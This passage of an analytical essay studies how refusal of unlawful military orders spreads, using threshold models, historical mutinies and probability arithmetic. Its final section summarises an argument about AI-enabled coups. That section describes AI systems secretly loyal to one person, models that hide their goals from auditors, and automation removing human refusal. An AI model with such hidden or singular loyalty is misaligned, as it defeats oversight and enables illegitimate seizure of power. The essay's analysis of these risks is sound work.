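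Suppose four officers are each willing to refuse an order, but only if sure that at least two of the others will refuse too. Adams and Clark each talk to Brown and Diaz, but Adams and Clark never talk to each other, and neither do Brown and Diaz. Adams knows that Brown and Diaz are willing, but she doesn't know about Clark. If Clark were unwilling, Brown would know of only one willing colleague, Adams, and would not refuse. Adams cannot rule that out, so she does not refuse, and the other three reason in the same way. All four obey, although each of them knows that enough of the others are willing.

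If a link between Adams and Clark replaces the one between Clark and Diaz, there are still four links, but Adams, Brown and Clark can now all talk to one another. Each knows that the other two are willing and that they know it too, so all three refuse.

Conversation can also restart the cascade in Granovetter's stalled crew. After the first refusal, two operators with a threshold of 2 each need to see one more. If they only watch each other, neither will refuse. If they can talk, they can agree to refuse together, which makes three refusals, enough for the operator with a threshold of 3 to join and then everyone else. The extreme fragility of Granovetter's example therefore depends on people watching one another without talking.

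The kind of contact that best helps refusal spread depends on how many people are needed. Chwe found that close ties help most when thresholds are low, because a few friends who all know one another can quickly establish that they agree. Looser ties help more when thresholds are high, because they reach more people. A flight crew might agree among themselves to refuse one mission, but a refusal that needs 300 people would depend on contacts between bases.

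### When software carries the orders

Nobody has tested these models on soldiers who receive orders through software. The results below come from applying Granovetter's model to invented crews.

In the earlier example of 100 operators with thresholds from 0 to 99, the cascade stops at one refusal if operators learn of only half the refusals. The first operator refuses, but the others count this as half a refusal, and the next operator needs a whole one. Counting half a refusal may seem artificial, but the cascade is also likely to end early if each operator has an even chance of hearing about any particular refusal. The operator with threshold 1 then has a one in two chance of hearing about the first refusal and joining it. If he does, the operator with threshold 2 must hear about both refusals, which happens one time in four. The chance of reaching even three refusals is therefore one in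 eight.

Almost anything stops refusal from spreading in that crew, so a sturdier one shows the effect of visibility more clearly. In this second crew, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, which is comfortably above Granovetter's critical value. About five of these operators would refuse even if nobody else did. If v is the share of refusals that people learn of, refusal now settles at the lowest point where F(vx) = x.

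| Share of refusals that operators learn of | Operators who eventually refuse, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | Nearly all |
| 75% | Nearly all |
| 65% | Nearly all |
| 60% | 11 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 25% | 6 |
| None | 5 |

A moderate loss of information barely affects the cascade, but a slightly greater loss ends it, even though the operators are equally willing to refuse in every row. A commander could therefore prevent collective refusal without hiding every refusal, and a software designer could prevent it by accident, for example by showing each user only his own tasks.

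Seating people at separate terminals has a similar effect. If the original crew, with thresholds from 0 to 99, is split into ten groups of ten and each operator sees only her own group, nobody can see more than nine refusals. The 90 people with thresholds of 10 or more will therefore never refuse. Refusal can spread beyond the first operator only if the operator with threshold 1 is in the same group, and the chance of that is one in eleven if the groups are random. If thresholds are percentages instead of counts, isolation does less to stop refusal, because one refusal in a group of ten looks like 10 per cent. Refusal could then spread through the whole group, but not to the other nine groups, because none of them contains anyone willing to refuse first.

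Isolation may also help bad practices spread. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, simulated people deciding whether to comply with and enforce a norm that a few fanatics supported and the vast majority opposed. Support for the norm could cascade when people saw only their immediate neighbours, but not when everyone could see everyone else. Approving targets without reading the file might become normal in the same way. An operator who sees two colleagues doing it has no way to learn that most of the force considers it wrong.

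If the software records who hesitates and who complains, refusing becomes riskier, so people wait for more others to refuse first. Suppose this monitoring raises every threshold in the sturdier crew by five, which moves the average from 25 to 30. Even if everyone still learns of every refusal, the number who refuse drops from nearly all to about four. A leader could reduce refusals even more by finding and removing the people who would refuse first. In the crew with evenly spaced thresholds, moving out the one operator with threshold 0 reduces the number of refusals from 100 to none.

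The leader would first have to identify that operator, but monitoring encourages people to hide what a leader needs to know. *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution* (Makowsky and Rubin, 2013) found in simulations that people concealed their preferences more as authority became more centralised, and that cascades were then larger when they occurred. By that reasoning, a closely watched force would refuse less often but more completely. A leader who understood this might hesitate to give an unlawful order because he could not tell whether one refusal would lead to others. He would lose that reason to hesitate if the software could infer private attitudes from how long people took over their work.

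A cascade takes time to build, so speed matters. In the sturdier crew with full visibility, total refusals after each round of news are roughly 5, 9, 14, 23, 46, 92 and 100. If each round takes 20 minutes, only 14 people have refused after an hour, and most of the growth comes in the next hour. Software that reassigned a refused task within minutes could have the strike carried out while the refusals still looked like isolated cases. It could also remove refusers from the shared display. If it removed the first five before anyone noticed them, the other 95 would see no refusals, and the cascade would end with the five who were willing to act alone.

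The same arithmetic favours refusal if software makes refusals more visible. Under a paper system, an analyst at one base might never learn that an analyst at another had sent back the same folder. If operators used to learn of half the refusals, a shared log that raised this to 65 per cent would take the sturdier crew from 8 refusals to nearly 100. An open channel would do more, because operators could also reply to one another and make agreements like the one that rescued the stalled crew. A log that everyone knows the others can see also comes closer to common knowledge than a private message to each operator would.

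The log would have to identify refusals clearly, because passive non-compliance looks like ordinary delay and so does not count towards anyone else's threshold. If half the people who refused the strike stalled instead of refusing openly, the others would learn of at most half the refusals, and the log would have made no difference. Granovetter discusses the same problem for people who adopt family planning but keep it quiet because they fear being in a small minority. The number of adopters may already have passed many people's thresholds without anyone knowing.

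The size of the audience could also matter. Twenty refusals are 20 per cent of a wing of 100 people but only 0.02 per cent of Maven's more than 100,000 users. An operator who waits for a certain number of refusals will find twenty equally encouraging in both cases, but one who waits for a certain share of people to refuse would be encouraged by the wing's percentage and discouraged by Maven's. Whoever controls the log also chooses which figure people see, and could delete refusals or report that every other unit has confirmed the order. That would have the same effect as the plotters' radio announcement, but it could reach every unit at once, with a different message for each.

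### Randomness

We have assumed so far that every operator follows his threshold exactly, so someone with a threshold of 20 never refuses after 19 refusals and always does after 20. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) relaxes this assumption. In its model, a person near his threshold might act either way, while someone far from it would rarely depart from it. On average, people departed from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time. Those who had joined could also drop out.

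In large groups, a little randomness in whether people followed their thresholds made the outcome more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 groups of 100 people, using Granovetter's average threshold of 25 and his critical standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed the thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the cascade failed in the rest. With a little randomness, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody acted before their threshold was met and filled the gap where the cascade would have stalled. Randomness could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and it never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded.

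The model's most dramatic results therefore deserve somewhat less weight. In a large force, a single missing person is unlikely to decide whether refusal spreads, because someone else will probably do something unexpected. The effect of poor visibility is more robust. When members of the crew with evenly spaced thresholds learn of only half the refusals, adding the same randomness raises the number who refuse from one to only about five.

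Randomness made groups of ten only slightly more predictable, since they offered few chances for anyone to act out of character. If software shrinks a targeting staff from a hundred people to ten, whether the staff refuses an order will depend more on who happens to be in it, even if the ten are no less willing to refuse than the hundred were. A program that always does its task does not make up for the ninety people removed, because it will never refuse on impulse.

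### What the models leave out

Thresholds, including a soldier's threshold for refusing, are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter acknowledges this, and he also acknowledges that inferring thresholds afterwards from the order in which people joined is circular. Researchers could still use thresholds inferred in one place to predict behaviour in another. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how thresholds varied with women's characteristics, then used those estimates to predict the outcome in the other five.

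When those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted far better than standard methods. When they explained less, it did worse. Nobody could have measured some of the characteristics beforehand, so even the good predictions were not true forecasts. Armies provide much less usable data, because mutinies are rare and soldiers have good reason to lie about what would make them join one. The models can show what would help or hinder a cascade, but not the probability that a particular squadron will refuse.

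Threshold models also assume that refusing gets safer as more people do it. Slee calls this assumption weak and notes that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew. A government can ignore a small protest but may feel it has to crush a large one. Refusing together can also be riskier under American military law, because prosecutors can charge it as mutiny, which in peacetime carries a far heavier maximum penalty than disobeying alone. The risk of that charge begins with the second refuser. If the operator with threshold 1 waited for one more person because of that risk, that alone would stop the cascade of 100.

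Some people may also join a refusal and then leave it. Granovetter mentions cautious rioters who would join a riot once half the crowd had joined but go home once 90 per cent had, for fear of reprisals. If many people behave like this, the number refusing may rise and fall without settling, and the rule that refusal stops where F(x) = x no longer holds.

The model's most serious omission for an army is organisation. Granovetter thought his model most promising where people have few established precedents and "little preexisting structure", which describes a crowd in a square much better than a battalion. Slee complains that the models built on this one neglect institutions, shared identity and symbols because these are hard to express as links in a network. Soldiers have ranks, regimental loyalties and years of training in acting together. A battalion may refuse because its colonel does,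 without each soldier counting how many others have refused.

In Kuran's account, leaders expose how widespread the discontent is, persuade people that they would be better off after a change, and make joining more rewarding. Granovetter lets friends count for more than other people in his model, and a leader can be represented the same way. If the lone refuser in the stalled crew is the squadron commander, and the others count her refusal as two, the two operators with a threshold of 2 join her, the count rises to four, and the cascade continues to all 100. Her rank would probably count for just as much if she told the crew to fly, and the distribution of thresholds doesn't determine whether she will refuse or give that order.

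## Mutinies that spread and mutinies that stopped

Threshold models leave out military organisation, but mutinies show that it can matter a great deal. In Petrograd in 1917 and Kiel in 1918, refusals spread from a few units to a whole garrison within days and helped to topple an emperor. The French army in 1917 and the British fleet at Invergordon in 1931 also had large mutinies, but most of the men refused only one thing and carried on with their other duties.

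### Petrograd, February 1917

The Russian government had planned for an uprising in its capital. General Sergei Khabalov's commission finished the plan in January 1917. Police would face the crowds first, Cossack cavalry would then join them with whips, and infantry would open fire only if both failed. Trotsky, in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, says the garrison had 150,000 soldiers but the plan could count on only about 10,000, because nearly all the units were reserves with little training. Trotsky was a Bolshevik leader who spent that month in New York, and he writes as a partisan, so his descriptions of the soldiers' moods deserve some caution.

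Strikes broke out on 23 February by the old Russian calendar, which ran 13 days behind the Western one. About 90,000 workers struck that day, and 240,000 were on strike two days later. The first troops to waver did not openly refuse orders. On the 24th, officers charged into a column of 2,500 workers, and the Cossacks behind them rode through the gap without attacking anyone. A worker who led the column remembered one of them winking. People beside the horses could recognise this passive non-compliance, and word spread that the Cossacks had promised not to shoot. On the 25th, according to several accounts, Cossacks fired on the mounted police. Trotsky mentions no punishment for any of this.

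That evening the tsar telegraphed Khabalov to end the disorders the next day. On the 26th the infantry fired on the crowds and killed dozens of people. A training detachment of the Volynsky Guards regiment did much of the killing. In the afternoon a company of the Pavlovsky regiment heard that other men from the regiment had been shooting civilians, and it marched out to stop them. It exchanged fire with the police, ran short of ammunition and went back to barracks, where officers arrested 19 of the men. No other unit had joined them, so anyone applying Granovetter's model that evening might have concluded that the cascade had failed.

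The mutiny restarted among men who had done the shooting. During the night Timofei Kirpichnikov, a Volynsky sergeant whom the soldiers knew as strict, agreed with other sergeants not to take the detachment out again. In the morning the soldiers refused together, and somebody shot their captain dead as he left. They could agree overnight because they slept in one building and could talk, and talking would also let Granovetter's stalled crew act together. After the killing they could hardly expect mercy unless others joined them. They went straight to the neighbouring barracks, where some soldiers came out willingly and others only under pressure.

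Soviet historians estimated that 600 soldiers were in revolt on the evening of the 26th, about 10,000 the next morning, 67,000 that evening and 127,000 by the evening of the 28th. The revolt grew fastest once a few regiments had joined and slowed as fewer were left to join, much as in the threshold model. But the estimates probably count whole units, and many of the men in them may only have stopped obeying and waited to see who would win.

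Officers could still give orders on the 27th, but each attempt to enforce them lost the government more troops. Khabalov sent about 1,000 men under Colonel Alexander Kutepov against the mutineers, and by evening most had disappeared into the crowd. Any reliable unit had to march through streets full of people urging it to change sides. Troops at the front were too far away for the crowds to persuade, but news also reached them slowly. *March 1st, 1917*, a diary entry by an officer named Petrushevsky at Dvinsk, several hundred kilometres away, records a traveller's report that two Guards regiments were still loyal. Petrushevsky wrote that nobody at Dvinsk knew anything, and he wondered why the government did not summon loyal troops from the front. The tsar had sent a general with a small force, which turned back short of the city. By then nearly the whole garrison had changed sides, and the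 tsar abdicated the next day.

### Kiel, 1918

The German mutiny began with an order that the admirals may have had no right to give. In late October 1918, while the government was seeking an armistice, the naval command prepared a last attack on the British fleet without telling the chancellor. Rumours of the plan reached the crews as the ships gathered off Wilhelmshaven. Many sailors believed the attack would wreck the peace talks, and many expected to die in it.

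On the night of 29 October, men on several battleships refused to prepare for sea, and stokers put out the boiler fires. A battleship could not move without its stokers, so a small part of the crew could keep it in port. Admiral Franz von Hipper called off the attack. Two days later, officers ordered torpedo boats to aim at the two most rebellious ships, the *Thüringen* and the *Helgoland*. The torpedo-boat crews obeyed, and the mutineers, who had nowhere to go, gave themselves up. The officers regained control of both ships, and the navy arrested several hundred men.

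To break up the trouble, the command then separated the squadrons and sent one of them to Kiel, its home port. On the way its officers arrested nearly 50 more sailors. The rest went ashore and set about freeing them:

- On 1 November about 250 sailors met in a trade union building and asked for the prisoners' release, which the officers refused.
- On 2 November, after the police had closed the building, the sailors met on a drill ground and called a larger meeting.
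- On 3 November several thousand sailors and workers marched towards the prison. A patrol fired on them and killed at least seven.
- On 4 November sailors armed themselves and elected councils. The governor, Admiral Wilhelm Souchon, called in infantry, but some of these soldiers joined the sailors and others turned back. He released the prisoners, and by evening the mutineers held the city.

Sailors then took trains to other ports and inland cities, where more garrisons joined them. On 9 November the chancellor announced the Kaiser's abdication.

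The command tried to end the mutiny by arresting some sailors and dispersing others, but both measures spread it. Sailors who disagreed about politics could all support a demand to release the arrested men, and the demand was urgent because the navy had shot two men for leading protests the year before. Splitting up a group can stop refusal from spreading, but here the command moved men who knew about the refusals into a town full of sailors and workers who had not heard about them.

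### Refusing to attack and refusing to sail

In April 1917 General Robert Nivelle promised the French army a rapid breakthrough on the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris. About 30,000 of his men died in the first ten days, and the attacks went on. In late April, soldiers resting behind the front began refusing to go back and attack. News of the refusals spread through rest camps, railway stations and leave trains. By June the unrest had reached around half of the army's divisions, and tens of thousands of men had taken part. Some waved red flags and demanded peace, and a few tried to get to Paris. But most offered to defend the trenches, and the units already in the line generally stayed there. The German command did not learn enough in time to exploit the crisis.

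The French refusals therefore spread widely but stayed limited to orders to attack. Many soldiers who would join their comrades in refusing a hopeless attack would never have helped them let the Germans through. Inkstick Media's *Unmaking Modern Strategy* describes how the scholar Eric Hundman divides military disobedience into defying an order, refining it, obeying it grudgingly and leaving the military. The French mutineers did two of these, defying the order to attack and grudgingly obeying the order to hold.

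Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May, gave the soldiers much of what they wanted. He stopped the large offensives and improved food, rest and leave. Under him, military courts also convicted more than 3,000 men and sentenced over 500 to death, although the army executed fewer than 50 of them.

The British mutiny began over naval pay cuts in September 1931, which would take some able seamen from four shillings a day to three. The Atlantic Fleet was at anchor off Invergordon in Scotland, and its sailors learned of the cuts from newspapers and the wireless before the Admiralty had explained them. They discussed what to do in the canteen ashore and on a football field. On the morning of 15 September, the crews of several large ships gathered on deck instead of preparing to sail on exercises. They cheered, and crews across the water cheered back, so everyone could hear which ships were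 still refusing. The cheering gave the crews something close to common knowledge of the refusal, and officers could not easily prevent it.

On most of the ships the men kept doing routine work and stayed civil to their officers. Rear-Admiral Wilfred Tomkinson cancelled the exercises and warned the Admiralty that matters would get worse without a concession. On the 16th the Admiralty promised to look into cases of hardship and ordered the ships to their home ports, and they sailed that night. The order split up the fleet, as at Kiel, but this time it came with a promise to the crews. The government later limited the cut to 10 per cent, and the navy discharged some men it considered organisers.

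In both limited mutinies, the men wanted something that their superiors could grant without giving up power, and the superiors granted much of it. The Petrograd mutineers had killed an officer, the Kiel mutineers had comrades in prison, and both faced governments that were losing a war and control of the streets. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. But an unlawful order may call for only a limited refusal. If the pilots refused to bomb the party office but flew every other mission, they would stop the strike while acting much more like the French infantry than the Volynsky regiment.

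### Comparing ships that mutinied with ships that did not

Famous mutinies are a poor sample because few people write about ships that had no mutiny. Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood (2015), in *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion*, compared 62 mutinies in the Royal Navy between 1740 and 1820 with 179 randomly selected cases of a ship observed for a year without one. They counted a mutiny only if the crew seized the ship or stopped its work. They used logbooks and crew lists to work out how many men were sick, how much the captain flogged, where the sailors came from and whether the ship had been in an accident. The team's later book covers 64 mutinous ships, according to ASU News' *ASU professor receives book award for social science history* (2021).

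They mainly distinguish structural grievances, the hardships sailors expected, from incidental ones, which came as a shock. Several shocks were strongly associated with mutiny, as was sailing with other ships. The figures below, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model, show how many times higher the odds of mutiny were under each condition. The second column comes from a check in which they estimated missing records.

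| Condition | Main model | With missing records estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on reduced rations | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Another 10 per cent of the crew sick | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Accident at sea during the year | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Ship serving in a fleet or squadron | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Forced recruitment, crowding and service abroad were not clearly associated with mutiny, and carrying more marines, who were supposed to keep order, did not deter it. Sailors tolerated moderate flogging. In the model, an increase from no lashes per man to three slightly lowered the probability of mutiny, but an increase from 15 to 16 raised it by about 11 per cent. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Social Order and the Genesis of Rebellion*, a summary of the project, names failed governance as the largest single factor. This fits the results for sickness, which a competent captain could do much to prevent.

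An epidemic or a cut in rations affects the whole crew at once, and every sailor knows that the others are suffering too. Hechter and colleagues argue that such a shock can partly substitute for a leader by giving people a common reason and moment to act. In threshold terms, it makes many people readier to refuse on the same day, and each can see that the others are readier too.

Sailors still had to trust one another. They used protest letters or secret oaths in more than half of the 62 cases, and probably in others where these left no trace. Some of the letters were "round robins", which the men signed in a circle so that officers could not tell who had signed first. This made it less dangerous to have a threshold of 0, meaning to act before anyone else had. The first movers tended to be people others already followed. Petty officers made up 13 per cent of the mutinous crews but about 30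 per cent of the 199 men the authorities named as leaders.

A larger share of Irish sailors, who had their own reasons to resent the Crown, went with a higher risk of mutiny. The increase was about 15 per cent on ships where few men had served together before and 3 per cent where many had, so closer ties within a crew did not always make mutiny easier. Hechter and colleagues suggest that captains found it easier to govern a settled crew well. The study cannot test the effect of shared quarters, because the sailors on every ship lived together.

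### How a mutiny came apart

The comparison leaves out the two great fleet mutinies of 1797, at Spithead and the Nore, because their ships influenced one another. At Spithead, off Portsmouth, the crews stayed united for a month and won higher pay and a pardon. The mutiny at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, began on 12 May and grew to 33 ships. It collapsed on 15 June without winning anything, and the navy hanged more than two dozen men. *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action* (Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran, 2016) explains why the Nore mutiny collapsed.

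A small group of plotters first swore an oath to find out whom they could trust. The mutineers later had every sailor swear loyalty to the cause. Taking this oath was itself a hanging offence, so a reluctant sailor who had sworn could be safe only if the mutiny won a pardon for all. The leaders also flogged or expelled opponents, and half a dozen crews joined only when threatened with another ship's guns.

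The mutiny depended on the crews believing they had no other way out. The leaders knew the government had already granted the fleet the Spithead pay rise and would pardon crews that returned to duty, but they kept this from the men or called it a fraud. Officers the mutineers had left on board tried to get the pardon read aloud. On 29 May the captain of the *Clyde* read it to his crew, who gave three cheers and sailed away under fire. Another frigate soon followed, and each departure made the remaining crews trust one another less. Pfaff and colleagues found that, across the fleet, ships stayed in the mutiny longer where the leaders had kept news of the offer from the crew. They found little sign that radical politics or a general fellowship among sailors held the ships together.

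The mutiny therefore shrank the same way it had grown. The government first offered safety to each crew separately, and a sailor would leave once enough others had left. People who refuse an unlawful order would be vulnerable to the same offer, and they might need to keep one another's trust for weeks.

### Chinese officials in 1967

Rebellion spread even faster through the Chinese government. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies inside his own party. Early in 1967 rebels across the country declared "power seizures", deposing local leaders and taking over their offices. *The Dynamics of Collapse in an Authoritarian Regime* (Walder and Lu, 2017) uses published local histories to date these seizures in 2,215 cities and counties. On 22 January the national media called on rebels to seize power. Rebels had done so in more than half of these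 places by the end of the month, and in more than 70 per cent by the end of February.

Most counties had too few students and workers for them to have carried out the power seizures. By the end of February 1967, 69 per cent of counties had experienced a power seizure, but only 8 per cent had reported that outsiders invaded government offices. Walder and Lu conclude that officials were overthrowing their own superiors. In one county, 520 of 883 officials had joined rebel groups by the end of November 1966.

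The seizures spread down the hierarchy. Before 22 January, 63 per cent of city and county seizures with a known date came before any seizure at the provincial level. Afterwards, only 15 per cent of counties moved before their province. Neighbours' examples hastened seizures before that date but not after it. Distance from the next higher level of government made little difference, because officials had telephones and radio. The median date was 27 January for places about nine miles away and 29 January for those about 112 miles away.

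Walder and Lu see a similarity to threshold models but reject the usual assumption, as in Kuran's account, that people have privately opposed the government all along. Many of the Chinese officials had defended their superiors until the autumn, when signals from Beijing made that loyalty dangerous. They changed sides to avoid becoming the purge's next victims. The strict discipline that had kept them obedient also made them quick to notice which side Beijing favoured.

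Mao had encouraged the rebellion, so these officials were not defying their top leader. The case shows how quickly people in a disciplined hierarchy will abandon their immediate superiors when a higher authority approves. If a supreme court or a chief of staff denounced the strike on the party office, refusal might spread down the ranks in the same way. But a president could appeal to junior officers first and turn them against any general who objected.

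### Few mutinies were about unlawful orders

Most of these mutineers rebelled over their own treatment or survival. Hechter and colleagues list 94 motives from the 62 mutinies they studied. Cruelty and excessive discipline make up 27 per cent, pay 16 per cent, and food, water and drink 13 per cent. No category covers an order to wrong somebody else. The French infantry did not want to die for nothing, and the sailors at Invergordon wanted their pay cut reversed. Even at Kiel, where the legality of the order was doubtful, fear of death probably motivated the sailors more than respect for the chancellor's authority.

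This limits what we can learn from these cases about the strike on the party office. A sailor who mutinies over bad food will eat better if the mutiny succeeds, but a pilot who refuses to bomb a building full of strangers gains little except a clear conscience, so her threshold may well be higher. Petrograd is the closest of the four cases because the Volynsky soldiers refused to shoot civilians, although they had obeyed the same order the day before and it came from their lawful sovereign. Beijing in 1989 and South Korea in 2024 are closer parallels.

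The records also favour mutinies that got started. Hechter and colleagues left out any that did not fully stop the ship's work, and they lost more than a third of the comparison cases they had drawn because the archives were incomplete. A refusal that a sergeant ended with a threat or a joke would rarely be recorded in a logbook. Historians therefore probably see a disproportionate number of refusals that spread, and anyone who estimated the chance of a cascade from their work would put it too high. There may also be an error in the other direction, since a captain who settled a dispute by giving way had good reason not to report it.

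### Operators at screens

The mutineers of Petrograd, the Nore and Invergordon all had somewhere to talk without an officer listening, such as a barrack room, the crew's end of the ship or a canteen. Operators who work in one building still do, but Maven's users are spread over many bases, and most go home after their shift. The Chinese telephones suggest that distance alone would not stop a refusal from spreading among these users. The greater obstacle is that they cannot lawfully discuss a secret target on a private phone, and their employer can read what they write on an official system.

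In many cases, they would also lack a common grievance. A pay cut or an epidemic affects everyone on the same day, but only a few people handle a false target folder, while those at the next desks work on other folders. An order to fire on demonstrators whom everybody has seen on television would give them a common grievance. A leader who used software to divide a campaign against his opponents into hundreds of routine strikes would avoid creating one.

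At Invergordon, crews knew who had refused first because they could hear the cheering. On a network, the software may hide a refusal from colleagues while showing the commander who refused first. Sailors used to conceal that by signing their names in a circle.

Leaving early refusals unpunished seems to have helped the mutiny spread in Petrograd, where the Cossacks' behaviour encouraged the crowd, but punishment did not reliably stop refusal. The arrests of the Pavlovsky soldiers did not stop the Volynsky regiment from mutinying, and the arrests at Kiel brought thousands into the streets. The Kiel sailors knew who had been arrested and where the prison was. But if a commander cancels an operator's access, her colleagues at other bases may notice only that her tasks have gone to someone else. He can also offer each remaining operator a pardon privately, whereas the captain of the *Clyde* had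 to make his offer in front of his whole crew.

The largest difference between the mutineers and an operator who refuses an order is what they controlled. The Volynsky soldiers had rifles, and the crews at the Nore had warships that the government needed too much to sink. The operator has only an account that someone else can close, so her refusal stops the order only if the command cannot carry it out without her.

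## How many refusals it takes to stop an order

An order can fail even if refusal never spreads. Off Wilhelmshaven in 1918, a battleship's stokers could keep it from sailing whatever its gunners wanted. When an order depends on many necessary posts, refusal at any one of them can stop it, even if nearly everyone else obeys.

### The arithmetic of necessary posts

The strike on the party office had at least nine posts, counting only the people who chose the target, planned the mission, flew it and assessed the damage. Counting everyone else the strike needs, such as armourers, fuel handlers and tanker crews, might bring the total to 60 if the aircraft has to come from a distant base.

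Suppose that each of n post holders decides independently and refuses with probability p. All of them obey with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one refuses and stops the order is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 per cent, this probability is about 23 per cent with 5 posts and about 95 per cent with 60. It first exceeds 50 per cent at 14 posts.

The 5 per cent figure is an illustration, though it is not far from the about 3 per cent of people who disobeyed in Emilie Caspar's earlier experiments. Soldiers deciding about a real strike could refuse much more or much less often.

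In this model, quiet refusal works as well as open refusal, even though it adds nothing to a cascade of refusals. If only one armourer can load the bomb, the aircraft stays on the ground whether he reports sick or announces that he will not load it.

Usually somebody else can load the bomb. If each of the 60 posts has one stand-in who refuses at the same rate, the probability of stopping the order falls from 95 to 14 per cent. With two stand-ins, a post goes unfilled only when all three people refuse, which happens once in 8,000 times. The probability of stopping the order is then about 0.7 per cent, even though an average of nine of the 180 people would refuse if asked.

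In this example, replacing people who refuse weakens the check far more than shortening the chain does. Five people whom nobody can replace are about thirty times as likely to stop the order as sixty people who each have two stand-ins.

### When refusals are linked

Members of the same force read the same folder and hear the same briefing, so their decisions are not really independent. Suppose the president's lie is convincing nine times in ten, and each person then has only a 1 per cent chance of refusing. One time in ten, something gives the lie away, such as campaign posters in the satellite imagery, and the chance rises to 41 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the results are very different from those for independent decisions.

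| Necessary posts | Stopped if refusals are independent | Stopped if refusals are linked |
|---|---|---|
| 60, no stand-ins | 95% | 51% |
| 5, no stand-ins | 23% | 14% |
| 60, two stand-ins each | 0.7% | 10% |
| 5, two stand-ins each | 0.06% | 3% |

Without stand-ins, the link between refusals makes the president's order more likely to succeed. When the lie is exposed, about 25 of the 60 people refuse, although one would have been enough, and the rest of the time there may be no refusals at all. With stand-ins, the link makes the order more likely to fail, because whatever alarmed the pilot is likely to alarm her replacements too. In the extreme case, where either everyone refuses or nobody does, the order fails 5 per cent of the time however many posts and stand-ins there are.

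A stand-in may also refuse because he knows that somebody else already has. If each stand-in who knows this refuses half the time, a post fails with a probability of 1.25 per cent, and 60 posts stop the order about 53 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. If software reassigned the task without showing that anyone had turned it down, the probability of stopping the order would fall back to 0.7 per cent.

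### What automation changes

Automation can reduce the number of necessary posts. If software cuts the posts needed for the strike from 60 to 5, the chance that someone stops it falls from 95 to 23 per cent, even if the remaining people are just as willing to refuse. They may well be less willing, because a president can handpick five people much more easily than sixty. If careful selection lowers each person's chance of refusing to 0.5 per cent, the chance that any of the five stops the order is about 2.5 per cent.

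AI can also make people easier to replace. A replacement pilot needs years of training and has to be at the right base, whereas a replacement remote operator may need only a login and a free terminal. The easiest replacement is a machine that never refuses. If one is available for a post, the person in that post can no longer stop the order by refusing.

Finally, automation can let each remaining person direct more force. Suppose a leader needs 200 of the army's 1,000 armed drones, and one operator in ten would obey him. If each operator flies one drone, the leader needs 200 willing operators but can expect only about 100. If each operator directs a hundred drones, he needs only two willing operators out of ten, and he has about a one in four chance of finding them even if he did not choose any of the ten.

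Concentrating force in fewer hands doesn't always favour the leader. If each operator had a 30 per cent chance of obeying, a thousand operators with one drone each would almost certainly supply the 200 drones he needs, but ten operators with a hundred drones each would fall short about 15 per cent of the time. A single refusal among the ten would also deprive him of a tenth of his force. Concentration helps a leader most when most of the force opposes him, because he then needs only a few operators to obey.

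### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes these changes to their limit. If an order has no necessary human posts at all, n is zero, and the probability that anyone stops it is zero however conscientious the army used to be. The argument has three main premises:

1. AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a leader needs.
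2. Those systems could be loyal to one person.
3. A small part of a force has sometimes been enough for a coup.

Together they imply that a head of state or senior officer might seize power without persuading any soldiers to help.

The replacement premise is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development, and that can control robots able to do everything a soldier does. Forethought noted in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. It expects armed forces to be cautious about full autonomy, but thinks fear of falling behind a rival would push them to adopt it.

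An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution it serves. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human troops, while a machine's loyalty depends on how its makers designed it. Forethought does not expect singular loyalty by default, because there would be pressure to make military systems obey the law. But the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that the machines follow his orders. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

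In one of Forethought's scenarios, singular loyalty arises without anybody planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival power, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots obey illegal orders. This is probably more likely than a conspiracy, because many officials could approve the purchase in good faith.

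An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution but serves someone else, as a spy does. That person might be an AI company executive who has no place in the chain of command. Forethought points to experimental models that hide their goals, but said in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect. Forethought worries that a leading developer could later have much better AI than the auditors who inspect its products.

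If a specification puts the president's commands above the law, an engineer or procurement officer can read it and object before the robots enter service. A secret loyalty removes their chance to object as well as the soldier's, because the people who test, buy and deploy the system do not know there is anything to refuse.

Even a leader whose machines seem obedient might doubt them. In a footnote, Forethought suggests that armies are less likely to deploy AI trained to take part in coups than AI with no training on the question. A leader could be unsure whether AI without that training would keep obeying him during a coup. That uncertainty could deter him, just as doubts about their troops' reliability have deterred other leaders, unless he could reliably predict what the machines would do.

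### How small a force is enough

Of the three premises, only the one about small forces has a historical record. Forethought cites three coups: 150 soldiers overthrew Léon M'ba in Gabon, 60 overthrew Christophe Soglo in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and a 1981 coup in Ghana needed only ten.

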